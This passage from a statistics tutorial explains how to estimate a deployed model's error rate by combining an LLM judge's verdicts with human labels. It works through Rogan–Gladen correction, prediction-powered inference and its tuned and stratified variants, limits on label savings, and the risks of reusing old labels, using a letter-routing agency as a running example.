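Squaring the three contributions, adding them and taking the square root gives a standard error of 1.7 points, compared with 1.4 from the 400 labels alone. A 95% interval that Lee and colleagues recommend, which adds a few imaginary labels much as the Wilson interval does, runs from 3.9% to 10.8%, while the Wilson interval from the labels alone runs from 5.7% to 11.1%. Judging 20,000 letters has made the estimate less precise, about what 250 human labels would give without a judge, because the correction uses the labels only to measure the judge's error rates and makes no direct use of the fact that 32 of 400 randomly drawn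 letters were wrong.

The TPR is by far the least certain of the three rates, but it matters less than the FPR because so few letters are wrong. When errors are rare, the FPR is the most important rate to measure accurately.

Uncertainty grows quickly as J shrinks, because the standard error is divided by J. If the agency had the lenient judge (TPR 25%, FPR 4%, J 0.21) and the same numbers of labels, the standard error at an error rate of 8% would be 5.4 points. Frequent false alarms also increase uncertainty, even when J is high. The strict judge (TPR 97%, FPR 15%) has a J of 0.82, higher than the agency's, but its standard error would still be 2.1 points.

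### Negative error rates

When the judge flags a smaller share of the pool than its measured FPR, the corrected error rate is negative. Software usually replaces a negative result with zero, which can be mistaken for evidence that the model made no errors. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI agents that handle customers' transactions, describes a batch in which the judge flagged nothing and people confirmed 23 defects. The correction cannot recover those defects from a flag rate of zero, whatever the TPR and FPR.

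Too few labels can produce the same result. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a judge to check whether the titles that language models recommended were in a catalogue. For one film catalogue, the human-labelled sample included only three titles that were not in the catalogue, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero. The study kept the raw rates as its main result.

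*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) had better conditions for the correction. It used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of comments on a scientific paper made a similar point, and estimated how often this happened from the verdicts on 65,704 pairs. The labelled sample had 164 pairs, 70 similar and 94 not. The judge recognised 61 of the similar pairs and wrongly matched 3 of the others, for a J of 0.84. Both kinds of pair were well represented, so neither error rate depended on a handful of labels.

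### When the correction beats plain labelling

Suppose the pool is so large that the flag rate has no sampling error. The variance formulas in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) then lead to a simple rule for a random audit sample. If r is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels:

variance with the correction / variance from the labels alone = (1 − r²) / r²

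The correction gives a lower variance than the labels alone only if r² is above one half, which means a correlation above 0.71. The agency's judge has a correlation of 0.62, so the corrected estimate has 1.6 times the variance of the estimate from the labels alone. With the same TPR and FPR, the correction would reduce the variance if between about 18% and 53% of letters were wrong, but by at most 14%.

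Lee and colleagues work out the same boundary for a judge that is equally accurate on right and wrong outputs. If the judge's accuracy is below 85.4%, the correction is never the better choice. At 90% accuracy, it is better when the model's error rate is between 17% and 83%, and at 95%, when the error rate is between 6% and 94%. A model good enough to deploy will often have an error rate so low that the correction is better only with an excellent judge.

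With real judges, the correction seldom reduces the number of human labels needed. Choi and colleagues had eight models judge one another's answers to multiple-choice questions, and calculated how many human labels the correction would need to match plain labelling. It needed fewer labels than plain labelling for only 6 of the 56 pairings of judge and model on text questions, and for none on questions with images. In the best case, GPT-5.5 judging the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B, plain labelling needed 1.45 times as many labels as the correction. Claude Sonnet 5 was right 84% of the time when judging GPT-5.5, but the correction would have needed four times as many labels as plain labelling.

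Running the judge also costs money, so for those six pairings the correction saved money only if a human label cost more than a break-even price, which ranged from 9 cents to $21.55.

### Choosing how many right and wrong outputs to label

These comparisons by Choi and colleagues favour the judge, because they assume that the evaluator can choose how many right and how many wrong outputs to label. Lee and colleagues give a rule for choosing. They first label a pilot of, say, ten outputs of each kind to get rough values of the judge's error rates, and then aim for:

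wrong labelled / right labelled ≈ flag rate / (1 − flag rate) × √((1 − TPR) / FPR)

(They count a correct answer as the positive case, so what they call specificity is the judge's TPR, and their sensitivity is 1 − FPR.)

In their simulations, this produced shorter intervals than labelling equal numbers of right and wrong outputs. Under the rule, the agency would label about 80 wrong outputs and 320 right ones instead of 32 and 368, which would lower the standard error only from 1.71 to 1.70 points. At an error rate of 8%, the agency would have to read about 1,000 letters to find 80 wrong outputs, and 1,000 random labels would give a standard error of 0.9 points without a judge. Letters that departments returned would be quicker to collect, but they would probably make the TPR look too high.

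The rule is more useful when labelled examples of both kinds already exist, for instance from an earlier project with the same judge.

### Whether the intervals can be trusted

The corrected interval may be wide, but it usually contains the true rate. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with a TPR of 70% and an FPR of 10%, using 1,000 judged outputs and 200 labelled ones (100 right and 100 wrong). They ran 10,000 simulations at each of 21 true error rates from 0% to 100%. The corrected 95% intervals contained the true rate close to 95% of the time at every error rate. Intervals around the raw flag rate almost never did, except near the error rate at which this judge's missed errors and false flags cancel out.

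They also tested the method on Chatbot Arena, a website where people see two models' answers to the same prompt and vote for the better one. GPT-4.1-mini judged the same pairs of answers, and they measured its errors against people's votes on a random tenth of the pairs. They estimated each model's win rate instead of an error rate, using the same formula. For six older models, the 95% intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of 100 random splits. The intervals were 18 to 27 points wide on average, so many would be too wide to show whether a model wins more often than it loses.

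Chen and colleagues got much worse results from newer Chatbot Arena data, with only about 45 labels per comparison and judges whose J was between 0.14 and 0.46. The corrected 90% intervals always contained the true win rate, but only because they were 76 to 96 points wide. Forty-five human votes alone would have given an interval about 25 points wide. Chen and colleagues also prove that, for large random samples and any imperfect judge, the correction is less precise than prediction-powered inference (PPI), which combines the judge's scores with the human labels in a different way.

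An organisation that has a fresh random sample from the pool it wants to measure therefore has little reason to use Rogan–Gladen. The method's main advantage is that it can also work without such a sample.

### When the error rate changes

Suppose the agency is considering a cheaper model. It runs that model on the same 20,000 letters without labelling any of the outputs, and the judge flags 13% of them. If the judge has the same TPR and FPR on the cheaper model's outputs, the corrected rate is (13% − 4.9%) / 70.1%, or 11.6%.

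Lee and colleagues prove that the formula gives the new error rate, regardless of the old one, as long as the FPR and J stay the same.

Other ways of using the labels do depend on the old error rate. In the audit sample, 57% of flagged outputs and 2.2% of unflagged ones were wrong. Applying those shares to the cheaper model gives an error rate of 9.4%, which is too low because a flag is more likely to be correct when errors are more common. At an error rate of 11.6%, about 67% of flagged outputs would be wrong. Lee and colleagues confirmed this with a simulation in which half the outputs to be measured were wrong, while the share of wrong outputs in the labelled set varied from 25% to 75%. Only the Rogan–Gladen estimate stayed unbiased. The three other methods that used the labels, including PPI, were biased whenever the two shares differed.

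Reusing the labels looks even better for comparing the two models. The FPR cancels out of the difference between them:

difference in error rates = difference in flag rates / J = 3% / 0.70 = 4.3 points

The standard error is only about 0.7 points. Getting the same precision from two separate random samples would take nearly 4,000 human labels for each model, and the agency has 400 in total.

All of this depends on the TPR and FPR staying the same. If the judge wrongly flags 7% of the cheaper model's right outputs instead of 4.9%, the cheaper model's true error rate is 8.8%, and most of the 4.3-point difference disappears. In general, the bias in the reused estimate is:

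bias = [ (1 − e) × (change in FPR) + e × (change in TPR) ] / J

Here e is the new model's true error rate. Labelling more of the old model's outputs does nothing to reduce this bias.

A change in the error rate may also change the judge's TPR and FPR. Medical researchers call this the spectrum effect. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* gives the example of a test with a fixed cut-off, used in populations where a disease is more or less common. As the disease becomes rarer, the test detects a smaller share of the people who have it and raises fewer false alarms among those who don't. Similarly, a better prompt might fix the obvious misrouted letters first and leave the subtle ones, which the judge also tends to miss. If the error rate fell from 8% to 4% and the TPR fell from 75% to 50%, a correction that still used the 75% TPR would give an error rate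 of 2.6%.

### One calibration set for two models

Fiedler simulated what happens when the assumption fails. Two models differed in accuracy by 5 points, and the judge had a J of 0.3 on the first model and somewhat more on the second. Reusing the first model's calibration set for both produced a bias that grew with the gap in J. When the gap reached 0.3, the corrected difference was further from the truth than the difference in the judge's raw scores, and its intervals contained the true difference less often.

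Fiedler then compared Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on four subjects from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with known answers. The judges read each model's reasoning without its final answer and decided whether the reasoning led to the right answer. Fiedler used a random third of the questions for calibration and the rest for testing. To imitate an organisation that has labels only for its current model, Fiedler measured each judge's error rates on Qwen's answers and applied them to both models.

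The table gives Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge and 95% intervals in brackets. The version of PPI shown divided its labels between the two models and used as many in total as the reused calibration set. Separate corrections used twice as many.

| Subject | True difference | Judge's raw scores | Corrected, Qwen's labels reused | Corrected separately | PPI |
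|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) |
| Biology | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |
| Law | +2.6 | +2.5 | +12.6 (−7.1 to +37.4) | −13.0 (−45.7 to +24.5) | +1.1 (−7.7 to +10.3) |
| Engineering | +1.2 | +9.3 | +20.8 (+12.2 to +31.9) | −7.3 (−29.1 to +12.2) | +4.4 (−4.9 to +13.3) |

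In biology, Gemma was the better model by 4.8 points, but the reused correction estimated that it was worse by 33 points, with an interval that excluded zero. The judge had wrongly flagged about 1% of Qwen's right answers and 25% of Gemma's. Applying Qwen's rates to Gemma counted those false alarms as real errors, and because J was only 0.38 on Qwen's answers, the correction then magnified them. Gemma's corrected error rate was 76%, while its true rate was 23%. The corrected difference also had the wrong sign with the second judge, Gemma 4 31B, at −22 points.

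Measuring the judge's error rates separately on each model avoided a confident wrong answer, but the biology interval was more than 100 points wide. PPI got the direction of the difference right with both judges but overstated its size, estimating it at 13 to 15 points. Three of its four biology intervals, one for each combination of judge and amount of labelling, excluded the true value. Fiedler takes this as a reason to doubt every estimate when J is so low. Chance may also have contributed, because all four intervals rely on the same random split of the questions.

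A judge's raw scores can give the right difference between two models' accuracies even when both scores are wrong. In law, Mistral Large overrated both models by about 39 points, so the errors cancelled out and the difference was almost exactly right. But it put Gemma's accuracy at 72% when the true figure was 33%.

PPI did better in these tests because it had labels for both models. Using it with reused labels would not avoid the problem. Fiedler proves that PPI becomes the Rogan–Gladen formula if it has to estimate one model's accuracy without bias from another model's labels.

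### Checks before reusing labels

Fiedler recommends measuring J separately on each model's outputs and reporting both values and their difference with confidence intervals. If the interval for the difference excludes zero, the organisation should not reuse the calibration set. The interval clearly excluded zero in biology, where J was 0.29 lower on Gemma's answers than on Qwen's (interval 0.13 to 0.46 lower).

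Reusing a correction can be unsafe even when it passes the check. In maths, the interval for the difference in J included zero with both judges, but the reused correction still showed a clear advantage for Qwen when the two models were practically equal. J can stay the same while the TPR and FPR both change, so it makes sense to compare those two rates as well.

The check also requires labelling outputs from both models, so reuse saves less. If the agency labelled 400 of the cheaper model's outputs, it could easily miss the rise in FPR from 4.9% to 7%, because the standard error of that comparison is about 1.7 points. It could also use those 400 labels to estimate the cheaper model's error rate directly.

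Reusing labels is therefore easiest to justify when J is high, the two sets of outputs are similar, and the difference in flag rates is too large for a small change in the FPR to explain. If the judge flagged 40% of the cheaper model's outputs, the agency could safely reject that model even if it labelled far fewer than 400 of them.

### Estimating everything together within bounds

Rogan–Gladen measures the judge first and then corrects the count. Maximum likelihood estimates the error rate, TPR and FPR together by choosing the values that make all the data most probable. The data are the four counts in the table of human and judge labels, plus the numbers of flagged and unflagged outputs in the rest of the pool. Unlike Rogan–Gladen, this method uses the 32 wrong outputs in 400 as direct evidence about the error rate. For the agency it gives 7.7%, with a standard error of about 1.1 points,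 which is smaller than that of either the correction or the labels alone. Chen and colleagues show that for right-or-wrong labels and large samples, maximum likelihood is as precise as the best version of PPI.

Shen and colleagues limit the judge's error rates so that a small labelled sample can't lead to implausible values. They calculate a 75% interval for the TPR and another for the FPR from the labelled outputs, and allow only values inside them. The intervals are wider when there are fewer labels. For the agency, they would be about 65% to 82% for the TPR and 3.8% to 6.5% for the FPR. The unrestricted estimates fall inside both, so the limits would leave the answer at 7.7%. The limits matter when the pool's flag rate and the labelled sample conflict, which is more likely with few labels.

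Shen and colleagues tested the method on a classifier of toxic comments and on a chatbot's unsafe replies. The limits reduced the estimate's mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with PPI and similar methods. When they divided the outputs into three groups by the judge's confidence and estimated the rates separately in each, the reduction rose to about 23% for the comments and just over 30% for the replies. The gains were largest when labels were scarce.

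But the limits bias the estimate if they exclude the judge's true TPR or FPR. Shen and colleagues analyse the simplest case, in which the evaluator fixes both rates in advance at slightly wrong values, and show that no amount of data removes the resulting bias. When failures are rare, an error in the FPR causes most of the bias, as it does in the Rogan–Gladen formula. Their theory doesn't cover the method they tested, which uses the same labels to set the limits and to make the estimate.

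Maximum likelihood, with or without limits, also assumes that the labelled outputs and the pool have the same error rate. The agency could use it for this month's letters, but not to evaluate the cheaper model with labelled outputs from the current model.

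## Combining judge scores and human labels: prediction-powered inference

The Rogan–Gladen formula uses the agency's 400 labels only to measure the judge's error rates. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) also treats them as a random sample of the pool, which they are, and uses the judge's verdicts to reduce the sampling error in the estimate.

### From the flag rate to an unbiased estimate

PPI starts with the judge's count. Of the 19,600 outputs that nobody has labelled, the judge flagged 10.0%. In the audit sample it flagged 10.5%, while people found only 8% wrong, so there its count was 2.5 points too high. If the same is true of the rest of the pool, the agency can subtract 2.5 points:

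estimate = flag rate in the pool + (error rate in the audit sample − flag rate in the audit sample)

This gives 10.0% + (8.0% − 10.5%), or 7.5%.

The estimate is unbiased however bad the judge is, even if it flags outputs by tossing a coin. Over repeated audit samples, the average share of wrong outputs equals the pool's true error rate, and the average share of flagged outputs equals the pool's flag rate. The estimate adds the pool's flag rate and subtracts the sample's, so the two cancel on average and leave the true error rate. This requires the labelled outputs to be a random draw from the pool, and the judge to be the same for the sample and the pool.

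A bad judge does make the estimate less precise. The 2.5-point gap is the average of 400 numbers: +1 for each of the 8 errors that the judge missed, −1 for each of the 18 correct outputs that it flagged, and 0 for the other 374. These numbers have a variance of 26/400 − 0.025², or 0.064, compared with 0.08 × 0.92, or 0.074, for the human labels. Dividing 0.064 by 400, adding a small amount for chance variation in the pool's flag rate and taking the square root gives a standard error of 1.29 points, compared with 1.36 from the labels alone.

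That is a small gain for judging 20,000 letters. PPI gains precision here only because the judge disagrees with people on fewer outputs (26) than the model gets wrong (32). If the judge disagreed with people much more often, this version of PPI would be less precise than using the human labels alone.

### How much weight to give the judge

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, removed this risk by adding a weight, λ. Rearranging the formula shows where it goes:

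estimate = error rate in the audit sample + λ × (flag rate in the pool − flag rate in the audit sample)

Setting λ = 1 gives the original PPI estimate, and setting λ = 0 uses only the human labels. The term in brackets averages zero over repeated samples, so the estimate is unbiased for any λ fixed in advance.

The audit sample contained slightly more flagged outputs than the pool does, 10.5% instead of 10.0%. It therefore probably contained slightly too many wrong outputs, and the agency should lower its 8% error estimate a little. In the rearranged formula, original PPI lowers it by the full half point, as if every extra flagged output were an extra error. But 57% of the flagged outputs in the sample were wrong, compared with 2.2% of the unflagged ones, so swapping an unflagged output for a flagged one adds 0.55 errors on average. The correction should therefore be about 0.55 times as large.

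The algebra gives the same answer. Write Y for the human label and F for the judge's verdict, each 1 for wrong and 0 for right, n for the number of labels and N for the size of the whole pool. The variance of the estimate is:

variance = [Var(Y) − 2λ Cov(Y, F) + λ² Var(F)] / n + λ² Var(F) / (N − n)

Cov(Y, F) is the covariance, which is large when the judge tends to flag the outputs that people call wrong. Setting the derivative with respect to λ to zero gives:

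best λ = (1 − n/N) × Cov(Y, F) / Var(F)

For right-or-wrong verdicts, Cov(Y, F) / Var(F) equals the difference between the two shares, 57.1% − 2.2%. Multiplying this by 0.98, because the agency has labelled 2% of the pool, gives a λ of about 0.54. The estimate becomes 7.7%, with a standard error of 1.07 points.

The Rogan–Gladen estimate fits the same formula, with λ equal to 1/J. The agency's four estimates therefore differ only in how much that half-point difference in flag rates shifts them.

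| Method | λ | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | 0 | 8.0% | 1.36 |
| PPI with the best λ | 0.54 | 7.7% | 1.07 |
| Original PPI | 1 | 7.5% | 1.29 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 1.43 | 7.3% | 1.71 |

Chen and colleagues prove that, for large random samples, no other standard estimator is more precise than PPI with the best λ. In their simulations, with judges that were 60% to 80% accurate, tuned PPI typically gave intervals 35% to 55% narrower than original PPI did. When the judges were 60% accurate, the Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those from tuned PPI.

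The simplest 95% interval for the tuned estimate runs from 5.6% to 9.8%, which seems to rule out an error rate of 10%. But it has the faults of the Wald interval. Chen and colleagues calculate intervals on the logit scale, which stretches the region near zero, and then convert them back. For the agency that gives 5.9% to 10.1%, so 10% is still possible. (The same method applied to the labels alone gives 5.7% to 11.1%, identical to the Wilson interval.)

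### Effective labels

Putting the best λ back into the variance formula shows how much the judge helps. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels:

variance with the judge = variance from the labels alone × (1 − ρ²(1 − n/N))

Since variance is inversely proportional to the number of labels, this is the same as having more of them:

effective labels = n / (1 − ρ²(1 − n/N))

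The agency's ρ is 0.62, so ρ² is 0.38 and its 400 labels count as about 640. At three minutes per letter, the judge saves 12 hours of reading.

The table shows the formula applied to the agency's judge and to the lenient and strict judges from earlier, all with 400 labels and an error rate of 8%.

| | J | ρ² | Best λ | Effective labels, λ = 1 | Effective labels, best λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
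| Agency's judge | 0.70 | 0.38 | 0.54 | 445 | 640 |
| Lenient judge | 0.21 | 0.06 | 0.28 | 300 | 425 |
| Strict judge | 0.82 | 0.29 | 0.35 | 235 | 560 |

Without tuning, two of the three judges would make the estimate worse. The strict judge has the highest J but comes second here, because it raises so many false alarms that a flag is weaker evidence that an output is wrong. For this purpose, judges should be compared on ρ².

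ρ² also depends on how common errors are. With the same TPR and FPR, the agency's judge would turn 400 labels into about 845 if 30% of letters went to the wrong department, but into only 440 if 1% did. The judge helps least with rare errors, which are also the ones that take the most labels to measure.

Judging more outputs soon adds little precision, because the pool's size enters the formula only through n/N. If the agency had judged 4,000 letters instead of 20,000, its labels would still count as about 610. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Divekar, 2026) gives an example, estimating what share of a shopping site's top four search results were relevant. Adding 60,000 searches judged by Claude 3 Sonnet to 30 labelled by humans lowered the standard error from 4.45 to 3.50 points, about what 48 human-labelled searches would give alone.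 Judging 3,000 searches would have given almost the same result. Judging all 60,000 cost $946 with Sonnet. With a smaller model, Claude 3 Haiku, it cost $79 and lowered the standard error to 3.86.

Low bias and high agreement don't guarantee that a judge will reduce the number of human labels needed. Suppose 8% of letters contain errors and a judge flags 8% at random. Its flag rate would be exactly right and it would agree with people 85% of the time, but its verdicts would be uncorrelated with theirs, so adding them to 400 human labels would not make the estimate more precise. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, prove that such a judge can exist at any level of agreement short of 100%. The agency can't rely on the accurate flag rate because confirming its accuracy would take as many labels as measuring the error rate directly.

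### Why the saving rarely exceeds half

Dorner and colleagues' main result is a proven limit on how many labels any judge of this kind can save. If the judge agrees with the true labels at least half the time, but no more often than the deployed model is right, ρ² can't exceed 0.5. Using the judge is then equivalent to at most doubling the number of labels, however many outputs it scores. Dorner and colleagues also prove that no unbiased method based on the same yes-or-no verdicts can do better than PPI with the best λ.

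The agency's numbers show why there is a limit. Its model got 32 of the 400 outputs wrong, so a judge no more accurate than the model would disagree with people on at least 32. Suppose this judge catches 20 of the errors. The 12 it misses count as disagreements, so it must also flag at least 20 right outputs. However many errors it catches, it must raise at least as many false alarms, so at least half of its flags are wrong. At best, it could catch all 32 errors and flag 32 right outputs. That gives a ρ² of 0.46, which makes the estimate from 400 labels about as precise as one from 720 labels without the judge.

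The agency's actual judge disagrees with people on only 26 outputs, so the limit does not strictly apply to it, but a more general version does. If a judge makes ε times as many mistakes as the model, it can multiply the effective number of labels by at most 2/ε. That maximum is about 2.5 here, and the agency's judge achieves 1.6.

Dorner and colleagues measured the largest possible saving in labels for models from 2023 and 2024. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the saving with each of three judges was below a factor of two for every model except Llama 2 7B, which was far weaker than the judges. The factor was often well below two, even when the judge was somewhat better than the model. On MT-Bench, where experts compared chatbots' answers, the factor with GPT-4 as the judge came close to two in some cases but never reached it. Using the judge's probability for an answer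 instead of a plain verdict consistently increased the factor, but not above two when the judge and the model were about equally good.

These models are old, but the proof applies to any model and judge, as long as the judge is no better at judging than the model is at the task. That condition doesn't always hold. Some answers are much easier to check than to produce, and a team may have enough data to train a specialised judge. Organisations also often deploy a cheap model but can afford a much better one as the judge. For letter routing, checking an answer is nearly as hard as giving it, so a stronger judge is probably the agency's best chance of saving more than half its labels.

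Adding a weak judge's scores to the human labels may not help at all. In the Chatbot Arena comparisons where Rogan–Gladen did badly, Chen and colleagues calculated tuned PPI intervals 27 to 30 points wide, no narrower than the intervals from the human votes alone.

### When there are very few labels

With the best λ, the combined estimate is in theory at least as precise as one from the labels alone. But the agency has to estimate λ from the same labels, and if there are few of them, its value for λ can be far off.

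In *Regression for the Mean*, Eyre and Madras (2024) measured this effect on more than 50,000 answers from several language models, which people had marked as refusals or not. They repeatedly drew a small labelled sample and 1,000 unlabelled answers, estimated the refusal rate, and compared it with the true rate. Across all the models combined, PPI with an estimated λ was more accurate than the labels alone, but results varied widely by model. For one model, the typical error was about 30% smaller than with the labels alone, and for another it was up to 20% larger.

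They explain that λ has the variance of the judge's verdicts in its denominator. If the automatic labeller marks few answers as refusals, that variance is small, and a slight error in the covariance becomes a large error in λ. The agency would have this problem with a small sample, because its judge flags only a tenth of letters. A random sample of 20 letters would contain about two flagged ones, and 11% of such samples would contain none, which leaves λ undefined.

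Eyre and Madras propose ridge regression as a remedy. It adds a constant to the denominator, which pulls λ towards zero. They choose the constant by testing different values on held-out parts of the labelled sample. In the case where ordinary tuning did 20% worse than the labels alone, this version did about 10% better. It helped most with around 20 labels, and with larger samples it performed about the same as ordinary tuning.

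Arawjo uses a similar adjustment in the free software package evalstats, and also widens the intervals to allow for the uncertainty in λ. The package reports no PPI results with fewer than 15 human labels per group, and Arawjo advises collecting at least 30. In Arawjo's simulations, each human label counted as about 1.6 labels on average, and 1.4 in the worst case, when the judge's ρ² was 0.4, and as about 2.3 when it was 0.6. As a rule of thumb, Arawjo considers a judge with a ρ² below 0.2 not worth using.

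The ρ² of the agency's judge is slightly under the 0.4 threshold, but its kappa of 0.61 just meets the corresponding rule that Arawjo gives for kappa. The shortfall in ρ² is a poor reason to reject the judge, because the estimate comes from a sample with 32 wrong outputs and the true value could easily be 0.3 or 0.5.

For a model with a low error rate, even 30 labels are too few. Thirty of the agency's letters would include two or three wrong outputs on average. There is also a 13% chance that the judge and the people would agree on all 30, or a 36% chance with only 15 letters. The estimated gap between them would then be exactly zero, with no uncertainty, and the formula would treat the judge as perfect. To address this, Arawjo suggests adding two imaginary outputs to the labelled set, one that the judge wrongly flags and one error that it misses. This is a sensible fix, but it's better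 to keep labelling until the sample contains a reasonable number of real disagreements, with a stopping rule chosen in advance.

### Comparing two prompts

An agency choosing between two prompts wants to know whether the difference between their error rates is real. Ordinary tests on a judge's raw scores produce many false findings, so Arawjo built PPI corrections into nine common tests. These include t-tests, analysis of variance, and four rank-based tests that previously had no correction, such as the Wilcoxon and Mann–Whitney tests. The rank-based tests needed extra work because PPI corrects averages over separate items, while an item's rank depends on all the other items.

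Arawjo checked each of the nine tests on 2,046 simulated scenarios in which the groups did not differ, with various combinations of judge bias, noise and sample size. The false positive rate stayed close to 5%, even when several biases acted together. The corrected tests also detected real differences more often than tests on the human labels alone. For comparisons of three groups, the detection rate rose by about 9 percentage points on average.

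In a constructed example, a student adds rules for plainer writing to a feedback tool's prompt, and a judge scores 60 answers from each version out of 25. The true improvement is 1.5 points, but the new prompt also produces shorter answers, and the judge favours long ones. The difference in raw scores is −0.08 points, with an interval from −1.15 to 0.98, so the change seems to have had no effect. After a correction based on 15 human labels per version, the difference is 1.43 points, with an interval from 0.53 to 2.32. The correction works even if the student doesn't know that the judge favours long answers. Checking the judge's agreement with the human labels would not have revealed this bias on its own, because agreement was high (0.83, where 1 is perfect).

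When both prompts run on the same inputs, people should label both outputs for each input they review. PPI then uses the difference between the two human ratings and the difference between the two judge scores for each input. The relevant ρ is the correlation between these differences, because a judge can recognise difficult letters and still be poor at telling which prompt handled a given letter better.

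*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) turns this into a way of choosing between automatic metrics, including language-model judges. Its saving ratio is the squared correlation between the human and automatic score differences, averaged over all pairs of systems. This equals the share of human labels that the metric saves when the judged pool is very large. With a ratio of 0.4, an evaluation that would take 1,000 labels needs about 600. On data from annual machine-translation competitions, the ratio separated good metrics from bad ones more clearly than existing measures of agreement did, and ranked them more consistently. Scoring both systems in a pair on the same texts was generally more efficient than using different texts for each.

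Squaring the correlation discards its sign. A metric that reliably scored the worse translation higher would still have a high ratio, because PPI would give it a negative λ and save just as many labels. The ratio is therefore useless for deciding whether to trust a metric without human labels. With 30 labelled items, chance correlation alone would make an uninformative metric appear to save about 3%, so small differences between metrics mean little in a sample of that size.

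### Different weights for different kinds of output

A judge is often better on some inputs than on others, so a single λ is a compromise. Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024), in *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*, give the example of a judge that can easily check an answer about the capital of France but not one about the best way to cook a hamburger. They divide the pool into groups before labelling, estimate the error rate in each group with its own λ, and average the estimates, weighting each group by its share of the pool. They prove that in large samples the variance of the combined estimate is never higher than with a single λ. It is lower when the judge, or the model, does better in some groups than in others.

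Suppose three quarters of the agency's letters make one request and a quarter make several, and the 400 labels divide in the same way.

| | Labels | Wrong | Errors the judge caught | Right outputs it flagged | Best λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One request | 300 | 10 | 10 | 2 | 0.82 |
| Several requests | 100 | 22 | 14 | 16 | 0.35 |

These add up to the agency's original table. With separate weights, the standard error falls from 1.07 to 1.01 points and the 400 labels count as about 720 instead of 640. The gain is modest but worth having, since it needs no extra labels. Dividing the letters this way without a judge would make 400 labels count as about 440, so the judge multiplies the effective number of labels by about 1.6. Dorner and colleagues similarly found that when the model was as good as the judge, stratified PPI rarely did more than twice as well as stratified sampling without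 a judge.

Nearly 90% of the remaining variance comes from the letters with several requests, where the judge is weak and errors are common. Labelling more of those letters and fewer of the others would reduce this variance, provided the estimate accounts for the unequal chances of selection.

Estimating the error rate within each group is harder because each estimate has fewer labels. *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) combines several signals to make these estimates: judge scores, comparisons with other models' answers, the model's own confidence, and disagreement between versions of the judge's prompt. The formula for the gain is the one for effective labels, with ρ² replaced by the share of the variation in correctness within the group that all the signals together explain. The paper reports efficiency gains of 2.7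 to 11 times across eight public benchmarks.

Gains that large suggest that the combined signals identified right answers more reliably than the model produced them, in which case the limit that Dorner and colleagues proved would not apply. All eight benchmarks have definite answers that a strong model can often work out. Signals about a letter with two requests and an ambiguous rule would probably be much weaker. Fitting weights for several signals also takes more labels than fitting one, so Zhang and colleagues use ridge regression too.

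### Labels that don't come from the same pool

PPI makes no assumption about the judge, but it does depend on how the agency chose the labelled outputs. Suppose the agency had labelled only flagged letters, because those seemed the most useful to read. It would find 57% of them wrong, while the judge had called all of them wrong. The gap would be −43 points, and original PPI would put the pool's error rate at 10% − 43%, or −33%. The agency would notice this mistake because an error rate can't be negative. Labelling mostly the letters that departments returned, or the ones that are quick to read, would also produce a wrong number, but a more believable one.

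Arawjo's package draws the random sample itself and checks whether the labelled items look representative. If random labelling is impossible, Arawjo still recommends the corrected tests over tests on raw scores, but tells researchers to disclose that the labelling was not random. In the simulations, tests that compared both versions on the same items were most robust to mild departures from random labelling.

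Labels from an earlier period are more tempting, because the agency already has them. Suppose that in December the error rate doubles to 16%, while the judge's TPR and FPR stay the same. The judge now flags 16.1% of letters. The agency has labelled nothing since the summer, so it compares December's flag rate with the 10.5% in its old audit sample. The estimate again depends on λ:

| Method, with the old labels | λ | December estimate (true rate 16%) |
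|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | 0 | 8.0% |
| PPI with the best λ | 0.54 | 11.0% |
| Original PPI | 1 | 13.6% |
| Rogan–Gladen | 1.43 | 16.0% |

In December the order of the methods is reversed. Tuned PPI is the most precise with fresh labels because it relies heavily on the error rate that people found, but by then that error rate is out of date. Its interval would be as narrow as before, so the agency would see no sign of the problem in it.

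Rogan–Gladen is right here only because the judge's error rates have not changed. If the model were still wrong 8% of the time in December, but the seasonal letters raised the judge's FPR from 4.9% to 9%, the flag rate would be 14.3%. With the old labels, tuned PPI would estimate the model's error rate at 10.0%, original PPI at 11.8% and Rogan–Gladen at 13.4%. Old labels can't show whether the model's error rate or the judge's has changed, and Fiedler's comparisons of two models showed how much a judge's error rates can vary between sets of outputs.

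A small fresh sample can help. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, propose a check before anyone reuses old labels for a new model, period or group of users. They first use the old labels to convert judge scores into predicted human labels. They then label a few new outputs and test whether the predictions are right on average. If they aren't, the team has to fit the conversion again or stop quoting an error rate. In a trial with 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a conversion fitted to one model's answers passed the check for three similar models and failed for a deliberately unhelpful one, whose answers it overrated. (GPT-5 supplied the "true" labels in this trial, not people.)

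A deliberately unhelpful model is easy to catch. The agency's estimate of the gap between human labels and judge verdicts has a standard error of 2.5 points with 100 fresh labels and 3.6 points with 50, so such a check would often miss a 5-point change in the judge's bias. Passing it does not prove that the old labels are safe to use.

The agency would do better to treat the 100 fresh letters as a new audit sample. If it drew them at random from December's pool and combined their labels with the judge's verdicts on the rest, the estimate would be unbiased however good the judge was. If the judge were as good as before, the estimate would be about as precise as one based on 160 labels alone. If the agency replaces its judge but the letters and outputs stay the same, it doesn't need new labels. It can run the new judge on the 400 outputs that people have already labelled, as long as nobody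 used those labels to write the new judge's prompt.

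## Choosing which outputs to label

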